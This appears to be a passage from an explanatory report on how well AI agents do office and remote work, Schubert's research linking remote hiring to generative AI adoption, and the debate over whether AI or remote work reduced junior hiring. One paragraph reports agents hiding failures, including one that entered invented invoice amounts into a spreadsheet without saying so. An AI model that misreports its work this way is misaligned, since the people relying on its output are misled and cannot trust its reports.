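But some of the missing work, such as tutoring and managing projects, is missing because it depends on other people, and agents might do worse at it. Zapier, which makes software that connects business apps, tests agents on routine office work in its *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*. The jobs run across several simulated apps in sales, support, finance and human resources. Fixed rules check the state of the apps at the end and catch harmful shortcuts, such as emailing everyone in the company to be sure of reaching the right person. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% in September 2026, up from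 18.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Agents are improving quickly at such work, but they are still far from being able to do it unsupervised.

Jobs done mainly with documents can also be hard for agents. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests agents on 50 professional tax assignments involving 1,789 files, about 36 each. Agents are expected to notice problems the client may have overlooked, and an attempt passes only if it meets 95% of the grading criteria. The best model, Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8%.

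| Benchmark | Work | How it is graded | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, mostly visual or audio | People compare it with a professional's work | 21% (autumn 2026) |
| GDPval | Documents from 44 occupations | Experts choose between AI and human work | 85% wins or ties (GPT-5.5) |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and corporate law | AI checks a list of facts | 30% (February 2026) |
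| AutomationBench | Routine jobs across business apps | Fixed rules check the result | 41% (September 2026) |
| DAYJOB: Tax | Tax returns and advice | Criteria with a 95% pass mark | 11% of attempts |

These percentages measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. Tying with a human expert, for example, is a lower standard than meeting 95% of a tax specialist's criteria. Still, every benchmark here consists of work that someone could do at a computer anywhere, and the scores range from 11% to 85%, so an employer can infer very little about whether an agent can finish a job from the fact that it is remote.

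### Why a perfect score would not automate a job

Brand and Burnham expect agents that improve on the index, GDPval and APEX-Agents to become more useful in practice, but they think the tasks are too self-contained to show that AI can replace whole jobs. In these tasks, an agent gets one set of instructions, works alone and hands in one result. Employees spend much of their time finding out what somebody wants, asking for missing information and changing the work after feedback. They also have to know their company's policies and plans, which none of these benchmarks supplies.

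In the case of the disputed invoice for 120 chairs, the agent withheld payment and waited for a second delivery because no file recorded that the warehouse had refused the damaged chairs. The Remote Labor Index couldn't include a project like that, since Mazeika and colleagues kept only projects whose brief and files contained everything needed to finish the job. The rule is fair to the agents, but it excludes work in which a clerk has to notice that something is missing and phone the warehouse.

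Brand and Burnham therefore expect high scores to change office work roughly as coding agents have changed programming. People would do less of the work by hand and spend more time planning it, delegating it and checking the results. This is a forecast from two benchmark researchers, but it has some support from an experiment that recorded people and agents doing the same jobs.

### People and agents on the same tasks

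Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, hired 48 freelancers, three for each of 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They gave the same tasks to four agents, including Manus and ChatGPT's agent, and recorded every action the people and agents took. Both followed much the same steps, but the people used programs such as Excel and PowerPoint, while the agents wrote code 93.8% of the time, even to design slides and logos.

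The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the people's. Some agents also hid their failures. One that couldn't read scanned bills put invented but plausible amounts in a spreadsheet without saying so. Another had trouble reading the company reports it was given, so it searched the web for other copies. GPT-5.5's bathroom picture suggests that agents were still hiding failures in 2026, though OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra makes fewer misleading claims about its own capabilities than GPT-5.6 Sol (4.2% against 12.2%).

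On tasks that both agents and freelancers completed, the agents took 88.3% less time. Freelancers charged $24.79 per task on average, while the agent built on open-source software cost $0.94 or $2.39, depending on the model. The agent therefore saved 90.4% to 96.2%, or about $22 to $24 per task, before the cost of checking its work. At the agents' 2025 error rates, checking and repairs could have cost more than that.

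Running costs have also risen with ability. Mazeika and colleagues spent an average of $2.34 on each AI deliverable in 2025, while Fable 5 could spend up to $150 a project in 2026. If it had spent the limit every time, each of its 38 successes would have cost about $950 with the failures included, compared with an average of $633 for a professional. Actual spending was probably well below the limit, and model prices fall quickly. But even a low price per attempt understates the cost of using agents, because five out of six attempts fail and someone has to check which ones.

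Wang and colleagues also found that about a quarter of the freelancers used AI tools. Those who used AI for a single step, such as suggesting ideas for a logo, worked 24.3% faster than people without AI. Those who gave it the whole task worked 17.7% slower, largely because they had to check and debug the results. Judging by the percentages, the second figure is based on only about three people, who may already have been less skilled.

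Manus got stuck on one data analysis task while looking for the right files. After a person found them, Manus did the analysis correctly, 68.7% faster than the person working alone. This is only one task, but the obstacle was navigating a shared folder, which many remote workers do dozens of times a day.

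## Did remote work speed up AI adoption in firms?

Firms that keep their work well organized in digital form should get more out of AI agents, because an agent that can't find the right file gets little done. Deming thinks the pandemic pushed many firms to organize their work this way. Schubert has tested a related claim, that hiring more people for remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 caused firms to invest more in generative AI later. He calls the pattern an "organizational technology ladder" because adopting one technology changes the cost of adopting the next.

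His data come from Lightcast, a company that collects almost every online job ad in the United States. After dropping internships, part-time jobs and staffing agencies, he kept the 87,032 firms that placed at least ten ads in the year to September 2024. For each firm, he calculated the share of ads from January 2021 to September 2022 that offered remote or hybrid work, and the share from the year to September 2024 that mentioned generative AI tools or skills. The first period ends before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the later rush to AI can't have caused the remote hiring.

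### Finding a push towards remote work

Comparing the two shares would not show that one caused the other, because a firm's tasks or managers may explain both. Economists try to get around this with an instrumental variable, something that pushes some firms towards remote work and affects their AI adoption only through remote work.

Suppose such a push makes the share of advertisements offering remote work 10 percentage points higher in one group of firms than in a similar group, and the share mentioning AI is later 0.4 points higher in the first group. If the push can affect mentions of AI only through remote work, the extra remote work must account for the 0.4 points. If it can affect them in some other way, this calculation gives the wrong answer, and nobody can prove from the data alone that no other way exists.

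The push that Schubert uses is competition for staff. Many workers value being able to work from home, so a firm whose local rivals can offer it has to offer it too or risk losing people, provided its own jobs allow it. He measures both conditions in 2019, before the pandemic, with Dingel and Neiman's classification of jobs:

Instrument = average teleworkability of the jobs advertised in the cities where the firm hires × teleworkability of the firm's own advertised jobs

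The instrument multiplies the share of a firm's jobs that are teleworkable by the share of advertised jobs in its city that are. If 80% of jobs at an accountancy firm and 20% at a haulage firm are teleworkable, the instrument is 0.48 for the accountancy firm and 0.12 for the haulage firm in a city where 60% of advertised jobs are teleworkable. In a city where 40% are, it is 0.32 and 0.08. The instrument differs between the cities by 0.16 for the accountancy firm and 0.04 for the haulage firm, which makes sense because few lorry drivers can threaten to leave for a remote job.

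Schubert also controls separately for the two variables multiplied to form the instrument. Otherwise, the instrument would partly reflect higher AI use among office firms and in cities full of offices. With these controls, he relies only on the additional push that office firms get from hiring in office cities. He adjusts for industry and for the firm's exposure to generative AI, its remote hiring in 2019, and how often it already advertised for skills such as machine learning.

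To compare jobs within the same firm, he measures teleworkability by occupation instead of by firm. Other employers' remote jobs should attract an insurer's claims clerks more than its security guards. Comparing the two groups within one insurer removes the influence of anything they share, such as a chief executive who is keen on new technology.

### A large effect on a small number

The table gives the rise in the share of advertisements that mention generative AI, in percentage points, for every 10 points more remote hiring.

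| Comparison | Without the instrument | With the instrument | Average share mentioning generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between firms | 0.035 | 0.41 | 0.09% |
| Between occupations in the same firm | 0.005 | 0.71 | 0.13% |

An increase of 0.41 points is about four and a half times the average share of advertisements that mention generative AI. It would take a firm at the average from mentioning generative AI in one advertisement in 1,100 to one in 200. Ten points is also a big change in remote hiring, because the average firm offered remote work in 6% of its advertisements in 2021–22, and most firms offered none.

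Only 3.6% of firms mentioned generative AI, and Schubert estimates that 10 points more remote hiring raised that share by about 0.9 points. If both of his estimates are right, most of the 0.41-point rise in the share of advertisements mentioning AI must come from firms that would have mentioned it anyway and did so more often. The additional firms could account for the whole rise only if they mentioned AI in nearly half of their advertisements.

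The gap between the first two columns is harder to explain. The effect estimated with the instrument is about 12 times as large as the one estimated without it between firms, and about 140 times as large within firms. Schubert concludes that firms that freely choose remote work tend to adopt generative AI more slowly. That is possible, but the usual worry is the opposite, that keen firms adopt everything early and a simple comparison therefore overstates the effect.

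Noise probably explains part of the gap between the simple and instrumented estimates. The median firm-occupation pair placed two advertisements in the final year, so its earlier share of remote jobs probably also comes from a handful of advertisements. Random error in that share pulls the simple estimate towards zero, and the instrument corrects for this. The instrumented estimate also reflects only the firms that gave way to pressure, which may have responded more strongly than others. Even so, the 140-fold difference is a reason to trust the direction of the within-firm result more than its size.

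### How well the result holds up

Technology companies could skew the results, because many of them went remote and they also build AI. When Schubert leaves them out, the effect between firms falls by half, to about 0.2 points, while the effect within firms barely changes. So tech accounts for much of the headline effect, but not all of it. Among the remaining sectors, the effect is largest in finance and business services.

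People with long commutes gain more from working at home, so he also tries predicting remote hiring from the average travel time to work instead of the teleworkability of local jobs. The effect between firms is 0.46 points, close to the original estimate. Within firms it rises to 1.1 points, but commuting time predicts remote hiring too weakly there for that estimate to be informative. Leaving out San Francisco, San Jose and Seattle, or comparing only firms in the same metropolitan area, gives similar results.

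His last check is a placebo test, which found that the firms identified by the instrument were not already increasing their hiring for AI skills or advanced degrees between 2017 and 2019. They should have been if the instrument were just identifying firms already inclined to adopt technology. The test can't be used for comparisons within firms, because the instrument doesn't have the power to predict remote work in that smaller sample. The larger of the two headline effects therefore has no working placebo test.

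Schubert ran separate estimates for fully remote and hybrid jobs. Ten points more fully remote hiring raises AI mentions by 0.53 points, and ten points more hybrid hiring raises them by 1.75. But the same push increased both kinds of hiring, so he is dividing one rise in AI mentions by the increase in each kind. The hybrid figure is larger because hybrid jobs were rarer. The results therefore can't show which kind matters more, or test Bloom's idea that fully remote work is the most exposed.

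None of the checks rules out the possibility that office firms in cities full of offices might have adopted AI faster after 2022 even without remote work, because they had neighbours to copy, consultants to hire and competitors to keep up with. A placebo test on 2017–19 would miss these influences, since generative AI barely existed then. Controls for each city would also miss them if they affect office firms more than other firms in the same place. Commuting time may have the same weakness, because commutes tend to be longest in big cities.

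Still, the effect keeps the same sign under many changes of method, and the comparisons adjust for how well a firm's tasks suit both remote work and generative AI. The evidence that remote work led some firms to adopt generative AI sooner is therefore stronger than a correlation alone would be, but the evidence on how much sooner is weaker.

### When the first technology pays for the second

Remote work could also have slowed AI down, for example if people at home became so productive that replacing them made less sense. Schubert builds a small model to work out when remote work encourages a firm to adopt generative AI. It does so if

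Δc + gρD > gr

where

- g is the amount of work that generative AI would take over from people,
- r is the extra output people get from doing that work at home, mostly from saved time,
- ρ (rho) is the damage that distance does to the quality of decisions,
- D is how much the output depends on good decisions, and
- Δc is how much cheaper AI is to install because the firm has already invested in remote work.

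Suppose a firm's staff work from home and AI takes over some of their tasks. The firm loses the time that working from home saved on those tasks, which is worth gr. It gains gρD because distance no longer causes confusion on those tasks, and it saves Δc on installing the AI. Remote work raises the incentive to adopt AI if gρD + Δc > gr.

The saving Δc is the firm's investment in remote work multiplied by the fraction it can reuse for AI. A shared store of cleaned-up data might be almost entirely reusable, while a licence for video calls is of little use. For example, suppose g = 0.2, ρ = 0.1, D = 0.5, r = 0.15 and the investment is 0.05. The firm loses 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03 in saved time and gains 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01 from better decisions. If it can reuse half of the investment, Δc is 0.025, the total gain is 0.035, and the ladder holds. If it can reuse only a tenth, Δc is 0.005, the total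 gain is 0.015, and the ladder fails. The firm breaks even if it can reuse 40%.

So two firms that spent the same amount on remote work in 2020 could end up on opposite sides of the line if one bought data systems and the other bought headsets. How much of that investment a firm can reuse also depends on its staff. Schubert assumes that firms with more technical skills can reuse more, and he finds that remote hiring had a larger effect at firms that were already advertising data science and machine learning jobs in 2019.

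The condition is harder to meet for agents. If g doubles to 0.4 because an agent can take over more of the work than a chatbot, the loss rises to 0.06 and the gain from better decisions rises to 0.02. Reusing half of the old investment is then no longer enough, since 0.045 is less than 0.06. More capable AI is worth adopting for nearly everyone, so having gone remote first makes less difference. The ladder holds only if agents can also reuse more of the investment than chatbots could, which is roughly what Deming believes about written records.

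### Firms that ordered people back to the office

According to the model, firms that regret remote work should respond most strongly. Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, reportedly told staff that remote work "slows down decision-making". In the example, a firm that shares that view might have ρ at 0.3 instead of 0.1. Its gain from better decisions is then 0.03, which cancels the loss of saved time, so any reusable investment is enough to make AI the better choice. If employees won't return to the office, the firm can also reduce remote work by automating their tasks.

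The data fit this. Among firms that required some presence in the office, 10 points more remote hiring during the pandemic raised AI mentions by about 1 point, compared with 0.4 points among other firms. Within firms there was no such difference. Schubert infers that the discontented firms adopted AI broadly rather than aiming it at their most remote jobs.

This is Schubert's most interesting result and one of his least secure. He took the office policies from a crowdsourced website in March 2025, after the period in which he counted AI mentions. Under 1% of the firms count as having an office mandate. He matched the website to a database of mostly listed companies and treated every other firm as having no mandate, so the comparison is partly between large public companies and everybody else. He presents the result as suggestive, not as an effect of the mandates.

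### What remote work left behind in firms

Using the same instrument, Schubert looked at how remote hiring changed the rest of a firm's recruitment by 2022. Firms that did more remote hiring advertised more for computer occupations and for skills in data management, data science and machine learning. They also sought more managers, people with at least five years' experience, and workers for jobs that require social skills and decision-making. They advertised fewer repetitive jobs.

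Firms exposed to AI were also more likely to hire for it if they had more of these skills. This comparison doesn't use an instrumental variable, so it shows only a correlation. But it suggests that remote work prepared firms for AI partly by changing whom they employed. For example, a data engineer hired in 2021 to make sales records available from home could have connected a language model to them in 2023.

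Schubert also used a language model to sort transcripts of the same firms' earnings calls, in which executives talk to investors, from 2019 to September 2025. He then looked at what executives mentioned when they discussed investments in remote work.

| Investments made to support remote work | Share of calls | What made generative AI easier to adopt | Share of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity and work tools | More than half | Earlier machine learning or analytics | 47% |
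| Changes to workflows and processes | More than a third | Existing data systems | 44% |
| Data systems | More than a quarter | Existing cloud systems | 29% |
| Collaboration software | 17% | Security and compliance systems | 17% |
| Cloud and remote access | 16% | | |
| Security | 12% | | |

Data, cloud and security systems supported both remote work and AI, which is the best direct evidence that firms could reuse remote-work systems for AI. But the most common help with AI was earlier machine learning, which few firms would have bought for remote work. The executives also didn't say that remote work was why they had the data, and many firms were moving to the cloud before the pandemic.

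Collaboration software, which holds tickets and chat threads, is missing from the right-hand side. The workflow changes may include some of the writing down that Deming compares to packing containers. But the study doesn't count documents, and the evidence on mechanisms favours data systems and technical staff over written routines.

### What an agent needs to join a workflow

Schubert's data end in September 2024, before Claude Code came out. They count job advertisements that mention generative AI, so they include a firm looking for a marketing manager who can use ChatGPT but leave out employees who use it without being asked to. Whether remote work also helps firms adopt agents depends on what agents require and how much of that remote work had already provided.

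An agent that handles supplier invoices, for example, needs an account in the accounting system so that it can log in and the records show what it did. Its permissions might let it prepare a payment but not send one. It also needs connections to the software that holds the orders and delivery notes, and written procedures for when these don't match. Somebody has to decide when a person checks its work.

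| Requirement | What remote work supplied | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| An account | Ways for staff to log in from outside the office | An identity for the agent separate from any employee's |
| Permissions | Security rules for people working at a distance | Narrower limits, set action by action |
| Connections to software | Files and programs moved to the cloud | Tools that let an agent act inside each program |
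| Written procedures | More tickets, threads and shared documents | A single current version that an agent can find |
| A checking point | Little beyond approval steps that already existed | Someone with the time and knowledge to check |

On this account, remote work supplied much of the first three requirements and some of the fourth, but even the first three had to be adapted for agents. For example, firms usually give employees generous permissions because they trust them to avoid mistakes such as paying every invoice twice, and they have less reason to trust an agent that way. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study of software practitioners published in October 2026, reports that 70.1% of those surveyed pay close attention to permissions, although one interviewee became less concerned once the requests began to look alike.

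People are also writing some procedures down now, specifically for agents to use. Johnston and colleagues found that 26.6% of Codex users use skill files, which contain written instructions for the agent. A firm that never recorded how it handles late deliveries can write a page about it this week and have an agent follow it next week, so a stock of tickets from 2021 is helpful but hardly essential.

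### What holds agents back inside firms

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) examined AI agents in regular use. In 16 of its 20 case studies, the agents followed a fixed sequence of steps, which practitioners had usually adapted from an existing business process. One agent always looks up what an insurance policy covers, then reviews whether a treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It works out how to do each step but can't change the order. In the accompanying survey, 68% of agents ran for fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% for fewer than five.

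This supports one part of the remote-work argument, that agents are easier to introduce into work a firm has already divided into steps. But insurers had set procedures for assessing claims long before 2020, and the study offers no evidence that the steps came from remote work.

Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Agentic AI in Industry*, interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about software development. They placed each company on a scale from 0, where individuals use AI on their own initiative, to 5, where software maintains itself. Seven companies were at level 1, where the company provides AI assistants. Four were at level 2, where agents have limited jobs of their own, such as reviewing code or analysing faults. One was at level 3, where agents hand parts of the work to one another. That company had a single cloud platform and not much old software.

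A firm that had put everything in the cloud so that people could work from home would look rather like the level 3 company. But one case can't show that the company was at level 3 because of its platform, and the interviews don't include its reason for having the platform.

At the other companies, the obstacles were mostly about information. Different people maintained documents, requirements and regulations in separate places. Some firms kept confidential material on their own premises and so had to use smaller, weaker models for it. Agents also did badly with in-house programming languages and company jargon. Tests could catch some faults in the agents' work but couldn't show that it was what the firm wanted, so a person had to check it.

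These were software teams, which had been writing things down for years. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues mention a backlog of 100,000 tickets, too many for one person to track. If the pandemic left an accounts department with as many records, an agent there would have the same problem that developers' agents have now, which is finding a written answer and telling whether it is still right.

A third study is relevant to the ladder more generally, though it mostly covers chatbots. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) links OpenAI's records of ChatGPT Enterprise customers to the accounts of listed American companies. Firms that had accumulated more spending per employee on administration, sales and management by 2021 were more likely to buy the product in 2024 and 2025. Economists often use this spending as a rough measure of how much a firm has invested in its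 organisation. The association halves and is no longer statistically significant when the researchers exclude technology companies and others that do a lot of research.

Much of the spending behind this apparent progression is old. The measure adds up past spending and writes off 20% of it each year, so if a firm's spending was steady, nearly two-thirds of its 2021 total dates from before 2020. A firm that was already well organised could have managed both remote work and AI well, which is the explanation Schubert's instrument is meant to remove. Chatterji and colleagues don't claim that the spending caused the adoption, and they have no data on where people worked.

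### Easy AI and harder AI in France

The Banque de France, France's central bank, surveyed about 7,000 firms with at least 20 employees on how they used AI in early 2026. *L'IA s'installe dans les entreprises françaises* (Genre and Parpais, 2026) reports that 67% used generative AI. Only about a third used other kinds, such as machine learning on a firm's own data or software that recognises images. The survey leaves out trade, finance and public services, and covers roughly half the economy.

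Generative AI had also spread more widely than other AI. It had reached 64% of firms with 20 to 49 employees and 83% of those with 1,000 or more, compared with 31% and 60% for other AI. Genre and Parpais attribute the difference to what each kind requires. An employee can paste text into a chatbot, while the older kinds need orderly data and links to the firm's systems, so the firms that adopt them tend to be well equipped digitally already.

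On this evidence, remote work should have mattered little for the generative AI that most firms now use, because almost any firm could start using it. This is compatible with Schubert's findings, which are based on job advertisements and so cover the smaller number of firms that took AI seriously enough to recruit for it. But an agent with access to a billing system has more in common with the AI that is harder to adopt than with a chatbot, so a firm's digital preparation may well matter more for agents than it did for ChatGPT.

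The survey can't confirm this because it groups agents with tools for writing code in a residual category. Of the firms that use generative AI, 25% reported using something in that category. The obstacles firms reported are consistent with it, though. Among firms already using AI, 33% lacked technical skills, 27% cited rules on data protection and confidentiality, and 17% had incompatible equipment or software. Firms that did not use AI mostly said they had no use for it.

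One survey finding counts against remote work as the source of that preparation. Among firms using generative AI, 78% of those in information and communication had specialised tools such as assistants, code generators and agents, followed by 62% of makers of cars, aircraft and other transport equipment and 55% of firms in professional and scientific services. Factories are among the least remote workplaces. However, manufacturers' designers and engineers do plenty of digital work, and the survey did not cover who was using the tools or where.

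### Telework and office robots in Japan

Robotic process automation (RPA), a forerunner of AI agents, offers another test. RPA software logs in to ordinary office programs and copies, pastes and types as a clerk would, following fixed rules. Much like an agent, it needs an account, permissions and a written procedure, but it can't interpret a request phrased in an unexpected way. In *Are Software Automation and Teleworkers Substitutes?*, Baldwin and Okubo (2023) used the survey behind their VoxEU column to study whether RPA spread alongside telework in Japan.

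The survey covered about 10,000 workers in each of seven rounds between March 2020 and June 2022. The share who teleworked rose from 6% to 25% during the first state of emergency, then settled at 16% or 17%. Respondents also said which of 16 kinds of software they used at work. Some, such as video calls, chat and file sharing, help people work apart. Others, such as robotic process automation and automatic checkouts, automate tasks, and others help manage staff and accounts.

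The use of task automation grew more in occupations where the use of telework software also grew more. Management software showed no such link, or perhaps a slightly negative one. If the cause were that some employers like buying software, all three should have risen together. The pattern may therefore reflect a closer connection between telework and automation, but it is based on averages for only 38 occupations.

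Baldwin and Okubo also compared occupations' standard scores for potential remote work and potential automation, and found no clear relation between the two. This is weak evidence against the view that the same tasks suit both. But their automation scores come from Frey and Osborne, and those scores do no better than chance at identifying where agents work now.

The timing of the survey questions is also a problem. The first round, just before the pandemic took hold, covered telework software, but questions about automation began only in the second round, after the first state of emergency. If an employer bought video calls and RPA together in April 2020, the data would show an increase only in video calls.

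Workers' expectations in the September 2021 survey matched even more closely. Across occupations, the correlation between expecting to telework and expecting to be assisted or replaced by AI or robots was 0.86. Baldwin and Okubo point out that everyone who answered still had a job. If automation had already pushed some teleworkers out, those who remained could be using more of both technologies while the number of jobs fell, and telework and automation would look complementary in the survey.

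## Is AI or remote work behind the fall in junior hiring?

If AI agents take over remote work first, jobs that people can do remotely should shrink first, and they have for young workers. Lambert and Schindler's *The Broken Ladder* (2026) found that the share of new hires going to juniors in the US, UK, Canada and Australia began falling in late 2022 and reached 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level. The fall was larger in office jobs than in manual trades. But office jobs are also the most exposed to AI, and economists disagree about whether AI or remote work caused the fall.

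### How a comparison can blame the wrong cause

Most studies in this dispute use a method called difference-in-differences. An economist picks two groups of jobs, measures how much each changed over the same period, and subtracts one change from the other. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession, cancels out. The remainder is the effect of whatever affected only one group, as long as the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

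The method goes wrong when a second change affects the same group at about the same time and the analysis leaves it out. Economists call the missing change an omitted variable, and its effect gets added to the effect they are studying. Suppose AI has done nothing to junior hiring, and the junior share of hires has fallen by 5 points in remote jobs, because of remote work, and by 1 point in all other jobs. If 80% of AI-exposed jobs are remote, against 20% of the rest, the junior share falls by 4.2 points in the exposed jobs and 1.8 points in the others, so AI appears to have lowered it by 2.4 points. Comparing exposed remote jobs only with other remote jobs would give the right answer of zero.

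### A 19% gap among workers aged 22 to 25

The best-known case for blaming AI is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by three Stanford economists, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used records from the payroll processor ADP to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by GPT-4's ratings of how susceptible their tasks are to language models.

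Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three fifths. For every 100 young workers in the exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end, 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if those jobs had kept pace with the rest. About half of that gap is growth that didn't happen, and the rest is a fall in employment. The same calculation with data to July 2025 gave a gap of 15%.

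Older workers show no such gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. Employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, but those already in them did not start leaving or losing them faster.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think AI may be part of the cause, though they describe the gap and do not claim to measure AI's effect on it. Their most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly have Claude do a task for them, but not where they mostly use it as a helper. The link between automation and falling employment also weakens steadily with workers' age. They argue that we would not expect this pattern if remote work were the cause.

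Remote work could explain part of what looks like an effect of automation, because the regression on Claude use doesn't adjust for it. Remote work should also hurt the young most if it makes them harder to train. And Gallacher found that, among jobs equally exposed to AI, AI is less likely to help the worker in those that people could do from home.

### A second change in the same jobs

Lambert and Schindler argue that studies like this one fail to account for remote work. They ranked 683 occupations by exposure to generative AI and again by the share of job advertisements in 2021–22 that offered at least one remote day a week. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean the same order. Software developers and management consultants are near the top of both, and electricians and janitors are near the bottom.

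To separate the effects of AI and remote work, Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires, which Revelio Labs compiled mostly from LinkedIn profiles, and 407 million job advertisements. The data cover the four countries from 2017 to 2025. They measured the share of hires into the two lowest of seven seniority levels, and the share of advertisements asking for three years' experience or less. They estimated the effects of AI exposure and remote work on these shares, separately and together.

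The table shows how many more percentage points the junior share of hires had fallen by 2023–25 for each additional standard deviation of exposure (roughly, how far a typical occupation is from the average).

| Exposure | Level of comparison | Estimated alone | Estimated with the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote work | State and occupation | 1.69 | 1.42 |
| Generative AI | State and occupation | 1.34 | 0.41 |
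| Remote work | Firm and occupation | 1.88 | 1.57 |
| Generative AI | Firm and occupation | 1.59 | 0.45 |

When AI and remote work are estimated separately, each appears responsible for the fall in junior hiring. When they are estimated together, the effect of remote work shrinks by about a sixth, while the effect of AI shrinks by about 70% and is often statistically indistinguishable from zero. For job advertisements, the AI estimate changes sign. Construction carpenters and financial analysts differ by about two standard deviations in remote work. By 2025, the share of new hires who were senior rather than junior had risen by about five percentage points more in analyst jobs than in carpentry.

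A correlation of 0.77 means that the two rankings share about 59% of their variation (0.77 squared). The joint estimate therefore depends on the other 41%, which comes from jobs that rank differently on AI exposure and remote work. A Financial Times column in The Irish Times gives two examples. Lawyers can easily work from home but are less exposed to AI, and junior hiring among them has been weak. Receptionists are highly exposed but work in person, and junior hiring among them has held up better.

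Receptionists are a poor test of AI's effect, however, because far fewer of them use it at work than their exposure score predicts. Steady hiring of receptionists is therefore weak evidence about AI's effect in jobs where people do use it. The same problem affects the whole comparison between AI and remote work, because the remote-work measure counts what employers offered in 2021–22, while the AI measure is a forecast of what language models could do. Even if AI and remote work mattered equally, the remote-work measure would probably predict hiring better because it records what employers did.

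Lambert and Schindler tested for this in two ways. First, they simulated a world in which only AI mattered and added random error to the AI measure. Even when the error varied as much as the true signal, remote work wrongly appeared responsible only about 5% of the time. But this test doesn't cover errors that are not random, such as exposure scores that overstate AI use among clerks. Second, they tried other measures of both exposures, and the estimate for remote work was larger than the one for AI in 21 of 24 combinations. Two of the three exceptions used Dingel and Neiman's classification of jobs that people could do from home instead of job advertisements, and that classification also measures potential.

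In their strongest test, Lambert and Schindler compared firms that had advertised any remote jobs in 2021–22 with firms that hadn't but had similar exposure to remote work and AI. Juniors' share then fell by about 1 to 1.3 percentage points more at the firms that had advertised remote jobs. Lambert and Schindler had no equally broad record of which firms adopted AI. If remote hiring led firms to adopt AI, as Schubert found, some of the fall may have come through AI, and the test would still count it as an effect of remote work.

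Studies of actual AI adoption have the opposite weakness. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, whose work Lambert and Schindler discuss, found that slower hiring reduced junior employment at US firms that advertised for people to integrate generative AI. Those firms were probably more likely than others to have gone remote. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use to official employment records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release.

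### What distance does to training

Remote work can explain the fall in junior hiring only if it makes juniors less worth hiring. The best evidence that it does is the study Deming cites, *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026). At a large online retailer, it compared software engineering teams that had sat together before the pandemic with teams split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart. When the offices closed in 2020, the teams that had sat together lost their advantage over the split teams.

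Before everyone began working from home, engineers whose teams sat together got 23.9% more comments on their code than engineers on split teams. Most of that advantage then disappeared, and a disproportionate share of the lost comments were useful ones. Engineers under 29 lost about two and a half comments per program relative to their peers on split teams, while Emanuel and colleagues could not detect a loss among older engineers. Adding one distant recruit to a team seemed to reduce feedback even between colleagues who still sat together, perhaps because the whole team then met by video, though this finding comes from only 16 teams.

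The retailer hired older engineers while its offices were closed and younger ones again after the offices reopened. For jobs away from headquarters, where nearly all recruits had teammates in other offices, it kept hiring older people throughout. This difference is hard to explain with AI or interest rates, which would have affected both kinds of job. But this is one firm in a field where colleagues comment on every piece of work, so the size of the effect may be different for accountants or consultants.

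The national estimate is less certain. *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel, 2026), a post on the New York Fed's blog, is based on the government's monthly household survey. Unemployment among graduates under 29 rose from an average of 3.1% in 2017–19 to 3.7% in 2022–25, while among older graduates it fell from 1.9% to 1.8%. In jobs that could be done remotely, the young graduates' rate rose by almost one percentage point. In other jobs, the gap between young and old widened in 2020 but soon closed again.

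Emanuel and colleagues estimate that remote work explains 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment between 2017–19 and 2022–24, since so many of them have jobs that could be remote. If their unemployment rate rose by about 0.6 percentage points, remote work would account for roughly 0.4 points, or four more unemployed people for every thousand young graduates in the labour force. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It attributes to remote work anything that affected these jobs differently from others after 2019, which could include the slump in technology hiring that followed the pandemic boom. The gap between these jobs and others persists when they adjust for AI exposure, but their measure of exposure is the same kind of forecast that may understate AI's part in Lambert and Schindler's results.

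Readers of the post objected that experienced workers may have crowded into remote jobs. The published reply was that this would require many people to change occupation, which is rare, and that the share of the labour force in these occupations has hardly changed.

Lambert and Schindler find the remote-work explanation encouraging, because firms can learn to supervise and teach at a distance. They think that if AI were the main cause, governments might need more drastic measures, such as wage subsidies.

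### Adjusting for remote work and education

In June 2026, Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026) that after removing the technology industry or dividing the data in other ways, "you still get this effect". His team's August paper broadly supports his claim for remote work, but less so for education. The table shows how much further employment of 22–25-year-olds fell in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth from November 2022 to June 2026. Its estimates differ slightly from the 19% figure because they compare only the top and bottom fifths and use firms present since 2018.

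| What the comparison adjusts for | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work, from job advertisements | 15.2 |
| Whether people could do the job from home | 17.3 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| Interest rates, remote work and degrees together | 8.0 |

Adjusting for remote work with the measure Lambert and Schindler use removes only about a sixth of the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that exposed occupations also did worse among jobs that people can't do from home, where remote work should have had no direct effect.

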